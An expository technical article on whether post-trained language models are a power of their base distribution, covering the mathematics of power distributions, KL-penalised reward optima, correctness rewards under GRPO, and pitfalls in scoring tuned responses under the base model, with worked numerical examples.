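# Measuring whether a post-trained language model is a power of its base distribution

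## What it means for a tuned model to be a power of its base model

Post-training turns a language model that has learned to predict text from the web and books into a chat assistant or a system that can work through math problems. Researchers disagree about how much the model learns in the process. The sharpening hypothesis is that post-training mainly moves probability toward responses that were already likely. In the exact version of the hypothesis, the trained model's probability for a response is the original model's probability raised to some power, then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one.

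### Probabilities of whole responses

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the text produced so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. To produce a response, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until it draws an end-of-text token. A response here means the complete output, including any written reasoning and the end-of-text token.

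The probability of a whole response, called its sequence likelihood, is the product of its next-token probabilities. For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 make a response with likelihood 0.18. The product shrinks quickly as responses get longer, and 500 tokens at 0.8 each give less than 10⁻⁴⁸. Researchers therefore add log-probabilities instead of multiplying probabilities. For the 500 tokens, the sum is about −111.6 in natural logarithms.

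Pretraining, the first and largest stage, teaches the model to predict the next token of ordinary text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues this training on example responses written by people or other models. Preference training uses people's judgements about which of two responses is better. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to predict those judgements, and the language model learns to produce responses that the second model scores highly. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the human judgement with a program that checks whether a response is correct, for instance by comparing its final number with the known answer. A common RLVR algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to one prompt, then makes those that scored above the group's average more likely and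 those below it less likely.

The base model is the model before whichever of these stages is under study, and the tuned model is the same model afterwards.

### The power distribution

Write p(y | x) for the base model's probability of response y to prompt x. The power distribution with exponent α is

q(y | x) = p(y | x)^α / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ p(y′ | x)^α.

The normaliser Z(x) is a sum over every possible response to the prompt, and it makes the new probabilities add up to one. Its value differs from prompt to prompt. A tuned model is a power of its base model if its probabilities equal q for some positive α.

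Suppose a prompt has just three possible responses, with base probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and take an exponent of 2. The squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. They add up to 0.38, and dividing each by 0.38 gives 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105. Other exponents work the same way:

| Response | α = 0.5 | α = 1 (base) | α = 2 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.415 | 0.500 | 0.658 | 0.866 |
| B | 0.322 | 0.300 | 0.237 | 0.112 |
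| C | 0.263 | 0.200 | 0.105 | 0.022 |

An exponent α above 1 sharpens the distribution, and one below 1 flattens it. As α grows without limit, all the probability moves to the most likely response. *Sharpen Without Search* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) explains the mechanism through ratios: the ratio between two responses' probabilities is raised to the power α. If response A starts out 1.67 times as likely as B, then α = 2 makes it 1.67² ≈ 2.8 times as likely. The normaliser cancels out of these ratios, so they can be computed without summing over every response a real model could give, which is infeasible.

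The exponent acts on whole responses. Low-temperature sampling, which applies an exponent to each next-token distribution separately, generally gives a different result.

### Four predictions

Taking logarithms of the definition gives

log q(y | x) = α log p(y | x) − log Z(x).

For a fixed prompt the last term is constant, so if the tuned model's log-probability for each response is plotted against the base model's, the points should lie on a straight line with slope α. In the example, the base log-probabilities are −0.69, −1.20 and −1.61, and the tuned ones are −0.42, −1.44 and −2.25, so every gap between responses has doubled. The residual is the part of the tuned log-probability that the best-fitting line doesn't account for, and under an exact power it is zero everywhere. Since the height of the line depends on Z(x), each prompt has its own line, and a plot that pools raw values from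 many prompts can look scattered even when every prompt fits perfectly. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) deals with this in its tests on chess models by centring the log-probabilities, which removes the constant and leaves only the slope to fit.

Under the power form, a line with positive slope α relates the tuned model's log-probabilities to the base model's, so if the base model makes response A more likely than B, the tuned model does too, and equal probabilities stay equal. We can test this without estimating α. If the measurement is good, a single pair of responses whose order reverses refutes the power form for that prompt.

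A power also gives zero probability to exactly the same responses as the base model. This alone predicts almost nothing, since language models normally give every token some probability. Dividing q by p gives a more useful prediction, which is that a response's probability changes by the factor p(y | x)^(α−1) / Z(x). For α above 1, a response therefore gains probability only if its base probability exceeds Z(x)^(1/(α−1)). This threshold is 0.38 in the example, so A gains and B and C lose. Sharpening can make a fairly likely response dominant, but it cannot raise the probability of one in the tail. In practice, researchers compare effective supports, meaning the sets of responses that each model gives more than a stated small probability, or produces within a stated number of samples.

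The remaining prediction is that, if training applied the same exponent to every prompt, the lines for different prompts should differ in height but share a slope. Exponents of 2 on algebra questions and 1.1 on requests for poems would contradict this prediction even if both lines were straight.

### Strong, weak and loose versions

In the strong form of the hypothesis, all four predictions hold and one α serves every prompt. A weaker, per-prompt form lets α vary between prompts but still requires the tuned model's log-probabilities to be a straight-line function of the base model's within each prompt. The rank-preserving form is weaker still and requires only that both models rank the responses to a prompt in the same order.

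Telling the two weak forms apart requires at least three responses. With only A and B, any change that keeps A ahead is a power for some value of α. Suppose training moves the probabilities of A, B and C to 0.80, 0.11 and 0.09. The order stays the same, but no single exponent can produce this change because the slope is 3.9 between A and B and 0.5 between B and C.

Much of the literature uses "sharpening" for something looser than any of these. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes the sharpening hypothesis as the claim that post-training amplifies a few high-reward kinds of behaviour already in the base model and suppresses the rest. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the word for a change that improves success on a single attempt but often narrows the range of problems a model can solve over many attempts. Both descriptions fit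 cases that the power form excludes. If training moves the probabilities of the three responses to 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05, diversity collapses and B, which the base model could already produce, becomes the most likely response. But A has fallen from first place to second, so the tuned model is not a power of the base, or even a rank-preserving change of it. Evidence that a tuned model is less varied than its base is therefore compatible with the power form but is a weak test of it.

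### Where the idea came from

Researchers compared post-training to a change of exponent before the argument about reasoning models, and an early example concerned chat assistants. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) tested gender bias by comparing the probabilities of 76 occupations after male and female terms and averaging the size of the log-ratios. RLHF models scored higher than the models they started from. As a rough heuristic, the paper suggests that RLHF lowered the model's effective temperature, and the starting models did score about the same when evaluated at a temperature of about 0.6. For a one-token answer, that temperature corresponds to an exponent of about 1.7.

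*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reports an experiment in the opposite direction, in which flattening an RLHF model's probabilities with a single temperature of 2.5 largely repaired its calibration on several tasks. Calibration is the match between the probability a model gives an answer and how often that answer is right. Raising a well-calibrated base model to the power 2.5 would produce this result, but so would many other changes, because calibration is an average over many questions and can recover while individual answers are still in the wrong order. Neither experiment checked for a straight line, and most of the direct tests since then have used mathematics or chess.

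*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) formally defines sharpening to study how a model can improve by training on its own output, without outside feedback. The definition covers any process that tilts a model toward responses with a higher "self-reward", a score that comes from the base model alone. The simplest such score is sequence likelihood. Others, such as length-adjusted likelihood and the model's own grading of its responses, can rank responses differently from likelihood, so the definition is much broader than a power of the base distribution.

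The claim that reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model became prominent with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They concluded, partly from pass@k results (pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct), that the reasoning in RLVR-trained models already lies within the base model's distribution. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) reasoned that if this claim is true, it should be possible to write down the sharpened distribution and sample from it without any training. They chose the power distribution, built an approximate sampler for it, and got scores close to those of GRPO on the MATH500 mathematics problems.

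This result gives the hypothesis only limited support. It shows that a power of the base model is good at mathematics, but the GRPO-trained model may not be such a power, since two quite different distributions can earn the same score.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) make a separate theoretical argument about chat-tuned models in *Verbalized Sampling*. They argue that human raters favour typical-sounding text, so preference training should raise base probabilities to an exponent above 1 and also multiply them by a reward tilt, a factor that depends on how good the response is. The result is a pure power only among equally good responses, such as several decent jokes about coffee.

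### Why the answer matters

If a tuned model is a power of its base model, anyone who has the base model and the exponent α could in principle compute the tuned model's probability for every response, without access to the training data or the rewards. Mathematically, *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) states that the powers of a distribution form a one-parameter exponential family whose only statistic is the log-probability.

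Sharpening can still be useful. Huang and colleagues treat the gain as computational, because finding a model's most likely response can be extremely hard even though scoring any given response is easy, and training can do that search in advance. If a question has one correct response with probability 0.3 and seven wrong ones with probability 0.1 each, sampling gives a wrong answer 70% of the time. Raising these probabilities to the fourth power and renormalizing increases the correct response's probability to 92%.

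But sharpening improves accuracy only if the base model already ranks the correct response high. In the three-response example, an exponent of 2 raises accuracy from 50% to 66% if A is correct, but lowers it from 30% to 24% if B is. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) shows that the gain in true reward depends on the covariance, under the power distribution, between that reward and the base model's log-probability. Sharpening therefore helps when likelier responses are correct more often, and hurts when they are correct less often. In the experiments in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026), faithful sampling from the power distribution likewise helped only when the base model was already reasonably suited to the task.

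Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, reason that if sharpening explains most of the gains from post-training, better sampling could replace much of that training, and progress would level off at a point set by the pretrained model. If it doesn't, reward design remains central. Shen and colleagues argue that the more reinforcement learning merely sharpens the base distribution, the stronger the case for using compute for pretraining instead.

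### Which model counts as the base

Developers usually train a model in several stages, and the model at the start of any stage could serve as the base. Researchers have chosen different ones. Yue and colleagues used pretrained models for mathematics, but for code they used models that had already been fine-tuned. Shen and colleagues used the SFT checkpoint in their chess tests. Oh and colleagues compared finished general-purpose models with their pretrained versions. One of Karan and Du's three "base" models, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, had already been instruction-tuned.

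If every training stage were a power, the choice of base model would change only the exponent. Raising a distribution to the power a and rescaling, then doing the same with the power b, gives the same distribution as using the single exponent ab. Abe's *Geometry of escort distributions* notes this rule for escort distributions, the physicists' name for power distributions. Squaring the α = 2 column of the table and rescaling gives the α = 4 column. An SFT stage with exponent 1.5 followed by an RLVR stage with exponent 2 would make the final model the third power of the pretrained one.

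SFT in particular may not produce a power of the pretrained model, because it can teach a format that the pretrained model rarely produced, such as answering a question instead of continuing with more questions. In that case, a later RLVR stage could produce an exact power of the SFT checkpoint that is not a power of the pretrained model. This matters most for chat-tuned models, where a comparison between the pretrained and finished models covers both SFT and preference training, so a poor fit doesn't show which stage caused it.

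## Which training objectives would produce a power, and which would not

Reinforcement learning trains a model to increase an objective, usually an average reward. For several common objectives, we can work out which distribution would score highest and check whether it is a power of the base model. A reward for correct answers, the usual objective in RLVR, doesn't produce a power, but the result can look like one in a regression.

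### Reward with a penalty for drifting

Let r(y) be the reward for response y to some prompt. If training maximised only average reward, the best distribution would put all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tied. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) calls this distribution collapse and points out that a perfect reward would not prevent it. RLHF therefore usually subtracts a penalty for moving away from the base model, which here means the model at the start of reinforcement learning.

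The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) log[q(y)/p(y)], where p is the base model and q is the tuned one. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With a coefficient β > 0 for the strength of the penalty, the objective for one prompt is

J(q) = Σ q(y) r(y) − β KL(q ‖ p).

To find the best q, define a candidate

q\*(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ p(y′) exp(r(y′)/β).

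Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log[q\*(y)/p(y)] + β log Z. If we substitute this for r(y) in the objective, the terms in log p cancel and leave

J(q) = β log Z − β KL(q ‖ q\*).

The first term doesn't depend on q, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when q equals q\*, so q\* is the unique optimum. It is a reward tilt of the base model, with exp(r(y)/β) as the factor. Korbak and colleagues interpret it as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and this factor as the evidence.

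### When a tilt is also a power

A tilt adds r(y)/β to a response's log-probability, while a power multiplies the log-probability by α. Apart from the normalisers, the two agree only if r(y)/β equals (α − 1) log p(y) plus a constant. The reward must therefore have the form

r(y) = a log p(y) + c, which gives α = 1 + a/β.

The constant c can differ between prompts because the normaliser absorbs it. A positive a sharpens the distribution, a = 0 leaves it unchanged, and a value of a between −β and 0 flattens it. If a varies between prompts, so does the exponent, as in the weaker per-prompt form of the hypothesis.

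Human ratings would also produce a power if they happened to rise exactly linearly with the base model's log-likelihoods. But when the penalty is weak, even small departures from that linear relationship matter. Suppose two responses have base probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and β is 0.1. The second becomes more likely than the first after training if its reward is higher by more than 0.1 × ln(0.5/0.3), or about 0.05. That difference is slight on a reward scale from 0 to 1, but the resulting reversal is enough to rule out a power.

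### Rewarding the model's own likelihood

The simplest reward that meets the condition is log p(y), the self-reward that Huang and colleagues analysed. Here a = 1, so the exponent is 1 + 1/β, as Tomihari and Sato show. A β of 1 gives an exponent of 2, and a β of 1/3 gives 4, the value that Karan and Du used in their sampler. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling* starts from a chosen exponent α and sets the reward to β(α − 1) log p(y), so β has no effect on the optimum.

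Rewarding a response's average log-likelihood per token, instead of its total, doesn't give a power. For a response of length L, the optimum is proportional to p(y) raised to 1 + 1/(βL), so the exponent depends on length. With β = 0.01, it is 1.5 for a 200-token response and 1.2 for a 500-token one. Averaging is an obvious way to counter an exact power's tendency to favour short responses. Each additional token lowers the total log-likelihood or at best leaves it unchanged, and training toward an exact power made the Qwen2.5-7B base model's outputs collapse into overly short ones.

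Huang and colleagues also studied a method without a penalty, in which the model generates N responses, keeps the most likely one, and is then fine-tuned on the responses it kept. Suppose N is 2 and the possible responses have base probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first is kept unless neither draw produces it, so its probability becomes 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. The other two end up with 0.21 and 0.04. The order is the same, but the slope of the new log-probabilities against the base ones is 2.5 between the first two responses and 4.1 between the last two, and a power would have a constant slope. A model that learned to imitate these selections perfectly would therefore be sharper than its base without being a power of it.

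The optimum of supervised fine-tuning is the distribution of the training examples, whatever the base model was like, so it produces a power of the base distribution only if the examples follow one. Tomihari and Sato arrange this by drawing approximate samples from a power of the base model and fine-tuning on them. There is no reason to expect ordinary chat data to follow such a power. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning can leave a model either less or more diverse than its target, depending on the model and dataset.

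### Human ratings that favour familiar text

Zhang and colleagues suppose that the reward for a response in RLHF is its true usefulness u(y), plus w times its base log-likelihood, plus a term that is constant for each prompt. They call the second part typicality bias, and point to psychological research showing that people tend to like and trust text that is familiar and easy to process. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

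q\*(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + w/β) exp(u(y)/β).

This is a power times a tilt, and the exponent is above 1 if w is positive.

To estimate w, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and computed each response's average log-likelihood per token under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM-4.5. They then fit a logistic regression that used the difference in this average to predict which response in a pair was rated more helpful. The estimates of w were 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of about 0.07. Moving from one standard deviation below the mean difference to one above it raised the likelier response's predicted chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points. When they used all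 28,283 pairs and controlled for the difference in correctness, the estimates fell to 0.46 and 0.49.

This is good evidence that raters prefer text that base models assign high probability. It is weaker evidence of bias, because equally correct responses can differ in clarity or completeness, and the more probable one may be more useful. A second check compared five smaller base models with the preferences in four datasets, and the models gave the preferred response a higher probability in about 52% to 62% of pairs. This check has the same problem because it didn't control for quality, and in one dataset GPT-4, not people, supplied the preferences.

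The estimates also can't be used directly to calculate an exponent, because the theory uses the log-likelihood of the whole response and the regression used the average per token. With β = 0.1, ignoring this difference gives an exponent of 1 + 0.57/0.1, or 6.7. If raters respond to the average, the exponent for a 200-token response is 1 + 0.57/(0.1 × 200), or about 1.03, which is barely any sharpening. The regressions also describe the ratings, not a trained model, so they don't show that any chat-tuned model is a power of its base, even among equally useful responses.

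### Rewarding correct answers

In RLVR the reward is often 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. The tilt then has only two values, exp(1/β) and 1, and the optimum in logarithms is

log q\*(y) = log p(y) + 1/β − log Z for correct responses,

log q\*(y) = log p(y) − log Z for wrong ones.

On a plot of tuned against base log-probabilities, correct and wrong responses fall on two parallel lines with a slope of 1, separated by a vertical gap of 1/β. Tuning moves probability from wrong responses to correct ones, but it doesn't change the probability ratio between any two correct responses or any two wrong ones. As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the distribution we would get by sampling from the base model and discarding the wrong responses. A reward with partial credit would add another parallel line for each level of credit.

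Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, of which A and C are correct, and training multiplies the weight of the correct ones by 4. This corresponds to a β of about 0.72. The base probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 become weights of 1.6, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.1, and dividing by their total, 2.8, gives the tuned probabilities:

| Response | Base | Tuned | Log base | Log tuned | Base to the power 1.63 |
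|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.4 | 0.571 | −0.92 | −0.56 | 0.487 |
| B (wrong) | 0.3 | 0.107 | −1.20 | −2.23 | 0.305 |
| C (correct) | 0.2 | 0.286 | −1.61 | −1.25 | 0.157 |
| D (wrong) | 0.1 | 0.036 | −2.30 | −3.33 | 0.051 |

A is still twice as likely as C, and B is still three times as likely as D. But an ordinary regression through all four points has a slope of 1.63 and an R-squared of 0.66, so the line accounts for 66% of the variation in the tuned log-probabilities. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match exactly, is 0.8. Someone who saw only these numbers might report moderate sharpening with some noise, even though the probability ratios among the correct responses and among the wrong ones haven't changed.

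The last column of the table shows that an exponent of 1.63 would raise the chance of a correct answer from 60% to 64%, whereas the tilt raises it to 86%. The exponent would also keep B ahead of C, while the tilt puts C ahead.

The slope is too steep because the correct responses in this example already tend to be more likely, so raising their probabilities lifts the right-hand side of the plot more than the left. If B and D were the correct responses instead, the same fourfold tilt would give a slope of 0.37, which looks like flattening. If A and B were correct, the slope would be 2.15, but the R-squared would be 0.91 and the ranking would not change, so neither the overall fit nor the rank correlation would reveal the tilt. Adding correctness as a second variable in the regression recovers a slope of exactly 1 in all three cases.

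There is a general formula for this distortion. If the responses are samples from the base model, the expected pooled slope with many samples is

1 + g s(1 − s) δ / V,

where g is the gap between the two lines, s is the base model's success rate, V is the variance of its log-probabilities, and δ is the average log-probability of correct responses minus that of wrong ones. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, show that s(1 − s)δ is also the rate at which accuracy starts to rise as the exponent increases from 1. The pooled slope is therefore above 1 on exactly those prompts where a little sharpening would have helped. Finding a steep slope together with a gain in accuracy doesn't show that sharpening caused the gain.

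This distortion should vary in size between prompts. Xiao and colleagues tested five exponents from 1 to 16 on 20 mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model reached perfect accuracy on one problem at an exponent of 2, but did best on another at 16. The relation between likelihood and correctness evidently varies a good deal even within one dataset.

Under GRPO, the gap between the lines for correct and wrong responses should vary by prompt, but every line should still have a slope of 1. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the effective reward depends on how often the model already succeeds. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) derives the optimum for repeated rounds of GRPO with a KL penalty. In every round, the tuned probability is the base probability times one constant for correct responses and another for wrong ones. Ignoring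 a small smoothing term, the gap is 1/(β√(s(1 − s))), where s is now the success rate from the previous round. This is 2/β for a problem the model solves half the time and about 3.3/β for one it solves a tenth of the time.

### Why real training runs may not reach these optima

Many runs have no KL penalty, and Mittal and colleagues cite several recent large-scale examples. With a reward of 1 or 0 and no penalty, every distribution that puts all its probability on correct responses is equally good. In the four-response example, the model could end up giving A two thirds of the time and C one third, or giving only A, or only C. The first outcome preserves the base model's ratio and the second is extreme sharpening among correct responses, but all three earn a perfect score. Which outcome training reaches depends on the algorithm, including any bias in GRPO toward responses that were already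 likely. The slope among correct responses alone is therefore informative, because the correctness reward doesn't explain a slope clearly above 1.

Runs with a penalty may stop long before the optimum. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) gives 0.04 as the default β in TRL, a widely used training library. With a reward of 1 or 0 and the ordinary KL penalty, this β would multiply the weight of correct responses by e²⁵, or about 70 billion, at the optimum. A model that began with a 1% success rate would then answer wrongly about once in 700 million attempts. A trained model that still fails such a problem in one attempt out of ten is far from the optimum.

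Early stopping keeps a model close to its base, so it acts somewhat like a penalty. But *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) expresses doubt that the Bayesian result of Korbak and colleagues strictly holds for this implicit penalty. Two models can have the same KL divergence from the base even though training shifted probability to different responses in each.

GRPO's penalty also differs slightly from the one in the derivation. It is an estimate of KL(q ‖ p) computed from sampled responses, and Vojnovic and Yun show that the gradient of this estimate, which drives training, is not the gradient of the true divergence. Where training settles, the penalty behaves like KL(p ‖ q), with the two distributions swapped. The resulting factor still increases with a response's expected advantage over others in its group, but it is no longer exponential. This changes little for a correct-or-wrong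 reward, since there are still only two factors and hence two lines of slope 1. For a self-reward, however, the plot would be a curve, so even training on the model's own log-likelihood would not produce an exact power.

These derivations also all assume that the probabilities for each prompt can take any values. In a real model, one set of parameters produces the responses to every prompt, so an update for one prompt can change the responses to others. A response that is never sampled gets no reward, and its probability changes only as a side effect of other updates. So even a run that closely followed the theory would show some scatter around the predicted lines.

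## Scoring responses under the base model

One way to test for sharpening is to sample responses from the tuned model and compute each one's probability under the base model. If training raised the base distribution to an exponent above 1, the tuned model's responses should on average be more likely under the base model than the base model's own responses are. The test doesn't need the tuned model's probabilities, so it also works on a model that outsiders can only sample from, provided they have its base model.

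### The procedure

For each prompt, the steps are:

1. Sample a set of responses from the base model and another set from the tuned model.
2. Run the base model over the prompt followed by each finished response. One pass gives the base model's probability for every token, whichever model wrote it.
3. Add the log-probabilities of the response's tokens, including the end-of-text token, to get a total score. Divide by the number of tokens to get a per-token score.
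4. Compare the two sets of scores for that prompt, and only then average over prompts.

Many papers report perplexity, which is e raised to the negative of the per-token score and is lower for more predictable text. A perplexity of 1.3 means the base model gave the response's tokens a geometric mean probability of 1/1.3, or 77%.

Small differences in perplexity correspond to very large differences in total probability. Of two 1,000-token responses with perplexities of 1.30 and 1.35, the first is about 10¹⁶ times as likely as the second. The power form concerns total probability, so a histogram of perplexities can look reassuring but provide little evidence that the form holds.

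### What a power predicts

For one prompt, write ℓ(y) for the base log-likelihood log p(y | x), and m(α) for the average of ℓ when responses come from the power distribution with exponent α. The normaliser is Z(α) = Σ exp(αℓ(y)). Differentiating its logarithm gives

d log Z / dα = Σ ℓ(y) exp(αℓ(y)) / Z = m(α),

and differentiating again gives

dm / dα = Var_α(ℓ),

the variance of the base log-likelihood under the same power distribution. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, prove this identity and also show that the entropy of the distribution falls as α grows. A variance can't be negative, so the mean never falls as α increases, and it rises unless all possible responses are equally likely.

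A measured mean log-probability therefore implies an exponent. For three responses with base probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the mean is −1.030 at α = 1, −0.911 at α = 2 and −0.771 at α = 4. If the tuned model's responses average −0.911, only an exponent of 2 fits. If they average less than −1.030, no exponent above 1 fits, so the tuned model is not an exact sharpening of the base model for that prompt.

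Many distributions over responses have the same mean base log-probability, so matching that mean does not confirm that the post-trained model is a power of its base distribution. For example, probabilities of 0.733, 0.067 and 0.200 also give a mean of −0.911, but they make the third response more likely than the second, which no positive exponent can do.

Rewarding correctness can produce the same misleading result. A pure correctness tilt changes the mean by (s′ − s)δ, where s and s′ are the success rates before and after training and δ is how much higher correct responses score than wrong ones on average. In the earlier four-response example with A and C correct, the mean rises from −1.280 to −1.195. Raising the base distribution to a power of about 1.54 would give the same rise.

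Comparing the whole histogram of scores is a stricter check. Under a power, the share of tuned responses with score ℓ equals the share of base responses with that score times exp((α − 1)ℓ)/Z. The logarithm of the ratio between the two histograms should therefore be a straight line in ℓ with slope α − 1. In the three-response case, the variance alone distinguishes the true power (0.103) from the distribution that is not a power (0.138). But a tuned model can match the predicted histogram perfectly without being a power. If two responses have the same base probability, a power must keep them equally likely, whereas a tuned model could move all their probability to one of them without changing the histogram.

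The total log-probabilities of real responses vary a great deal, so even modest exponents have a large effect. Suppose the responses to a prompt average −150 nats (units of natural logarithm) with a standard deviation of 15. The variance is 225, so an exponent of just 1.1 raises the mean by roughly 22 nats. At that rate, the mean would reach zero at an exponent of about 1.67, and the model would produce a single response with certainty. The variance has to shrink before then, which slows the rise, but a true exponent of 4, which researchers often use, is still very strong sharpening for long text.

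### Choices that change the score

The probability the base model gives a response depends on the prompt, including the template of instructions and markers around the question. Yue and colleagues gave the base and tuned models the same zero-shot prompt, and avoided worked examples that might have influenced the base model's reasoning. This is fair, but they noted that base models often gave unformatted or nonsensical responses to such prompts. If those responses also have low probability under the base model, a tuned model that had merely stopped producing them would look sharper, even if the relative probabilities of well-formed responses had not changed. Repeating the test with a second template would help show how much of any shift comes from format.

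Sampling settings can create sharpening where there was none. Yue and colleagues sampled both models at a temperature of 0.6, which already sharpens each next-token distribution. They also used top-p sampling at 0.95, which at each step keeps only the smallest set of likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. If this removed an average of 2% of the probability per token, the 600-token responses that remained possible would make up only about five millionths of the base model's distribution. Samples drawn this way come from altered versions of both models. When Yue and colleagues raised the RLVR model's temperature from 0.6 to 0.9 on the AMC23 problems, its output entropy rose from 0.22 to 0.47, roughly matching the base model's entropy at 0.6. The test should therefore sample at temperature 1 without truncation and score responses by the base model's raw probabilities.

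The end-of-text token belongs in the score because without it the product of token probabilities is the probability of starting with the response, not of writing it and stopping. This matters particularly for chat models, which often finish with an end-of-turn marker that the pretrained model rarely produced, so that one token can lower the log-probability by many nats.

Responses that hit a length limit have no end token to score. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) defines a capped model that gives each cut-off response the probability of its visible part and scores finished responses as usual. The capped model is a proper probability distribution, so the comparison stays valid if the same limit applies to both models. Discarding the cut-off responses would remove the longest ones and usually affect the tuned model more.

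The choice between total and per-token scores has the largest effect, because length distorts them in opposite directions. Totals favour short responses. In the same paper's measurements on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, the correlation between length and total log-probability was negative on every task and close to −1 on one. Per-token scores can favour long responses. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) found that tokens late in a response had higher log-probabilities than early ones, which raises a long response's average. For example, a 200-token response averaging −0.40 per token totals −80, while a 600-token response averaging −0.25 totals −150, so the longer response has the better perplexity even though the shorter one is e⁷⁰ times as likely.

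Both sets of responses should be scored with the same program, because different programs can give slightly different log-probabilities for the same model. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs*, by Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, reports that log-probabilities from two common programs were within 0.15 nats of each other per token. If the difference always had the same sign, it could reach 90 nats over 600 tokens.

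### What the scores of tuned models look like

Yue and colleagues ran a small version of the test. They picked two problems at random from AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, and drew 16 responses to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Base and 16 from an RLVR-trained version of it. They added 8 responses from OpenAI's o1 for comparison. The base model's perplexities on the RLVR responses closely matched the lower part of the range for its own responses. They concluded that the base model was highly likely to generate the RLVR model's responses.

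The shift is in the direction expected from sharpening, but the conclusion is too strong if it means particular responses. A 1,000-token response with a perplexity of 1.3 has a probability of about 10⁻¹¹⁴, so the base model would practically never write it word for word. The result suggests that the RLVR responses were, token by token, as predictable as the more predictable of the base model's own responses. It can't be used to estimate an exponent, because it covers only two problems and the scores are per token.

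Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, tracked perplexity through RLVR training on a subset of MATH500. As training went on, the tuned model's responses became more predictable under the base model, and responses sampled earlier from the base model became less predictable under the tuned model.

The reverse result does little to show that the post-trained model is a power of the base. Samples from any distribution have their highest average log-likelihood under that distribution, so responses drawn from the base model must on average lose total log-likelihood under any model that differs from it, whether that model is a power, a tilt or the result of random damage to the weights.

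Nguyen and colleagues' more useful finding is that the correct responses from the base model also lost likelihood during training. A pure correctness tilt would make every correct response more likely or leave its likelihood unchanged, so these runs did something other than multiply the probabilities of all correct responses by a common factor. Raising the base distribution to a power above 1 would explain the loss if these responses were too unlikely under the base model to gain probability. So would any other process that concentrates probability on a few solutions, including one that selects them for reasons unrelated to base likelihood.

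A result on agents, which act over several turns and see the result of each action, suggests the opposite. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) scored individual actions under the base model and found a mean negative log-likelihood of 12.20 for the RL-trained agent, against 10.25 for the base agent. A typical RL action was thus about seven times less likely, which looks like flattening, although the two distributions overlapped substantially. This does not cleanly refute the power form, which concerns whole sequences of actions, because a trained agent may reach different situations, take fewer steps or write longer actions. Still, anyone who claims that reinforcement learning always moves a model toward its base's likelier outputs has to explain this result.

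None of these studies scored a chat-tuned model's responses under its pretrained base. The closest evidence comes from Zenn and Geiping, who scored each model's responses under its own probabilities on IFEval, a test of instruction following. Across different prompts, pretrained models' more likely responses were correct less often, while post-trained models showed a small positive correlation between likelihood and correctness. If the negative relation also holds among responses to the same prompt, raising the pretrained model to a power would make it worse at following instructions, and chat tuning would have to do something other than raise it to a power.

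### Base, GRPO and power-sampled responses

Karan and Du compared three sets of responses to the MATH500 problems by scoring them per token under the base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The responses came from the base model itself, the same model after GRPO training, and their approximate sampler for the fourth power of the base model's distribution.

| Source of responses | Accuracy | Mean length in tokens | Per-token likelihood under the base model |
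|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 600 | Lowest |
| Power sampler, α = 4 | 74.8% | 679 | Higher, with noticeable spread |
| GRPO | 78.5% | 671 | Concentrated at the highest peak |

Ordinary low-temperature sampling scored 69.0% with no training and no search over whole responses, so it accounts for most of the gain over the base model.

The GRPO responses were more likely under the base model than the power samples, and their scores were more tightly grouped. This supports sharpening in the loose sense that GRPO favours text that is predictable under the base model, but it doesn't identify a power or show that GRPO acted like an exponent above 4. The histograms pool 500 problems, so their spread mixes variation within problems with differences between easy and hard ones, and the identity above applies only to the variation within problems. They also use per-token scores, while the tuned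 responses are longer.

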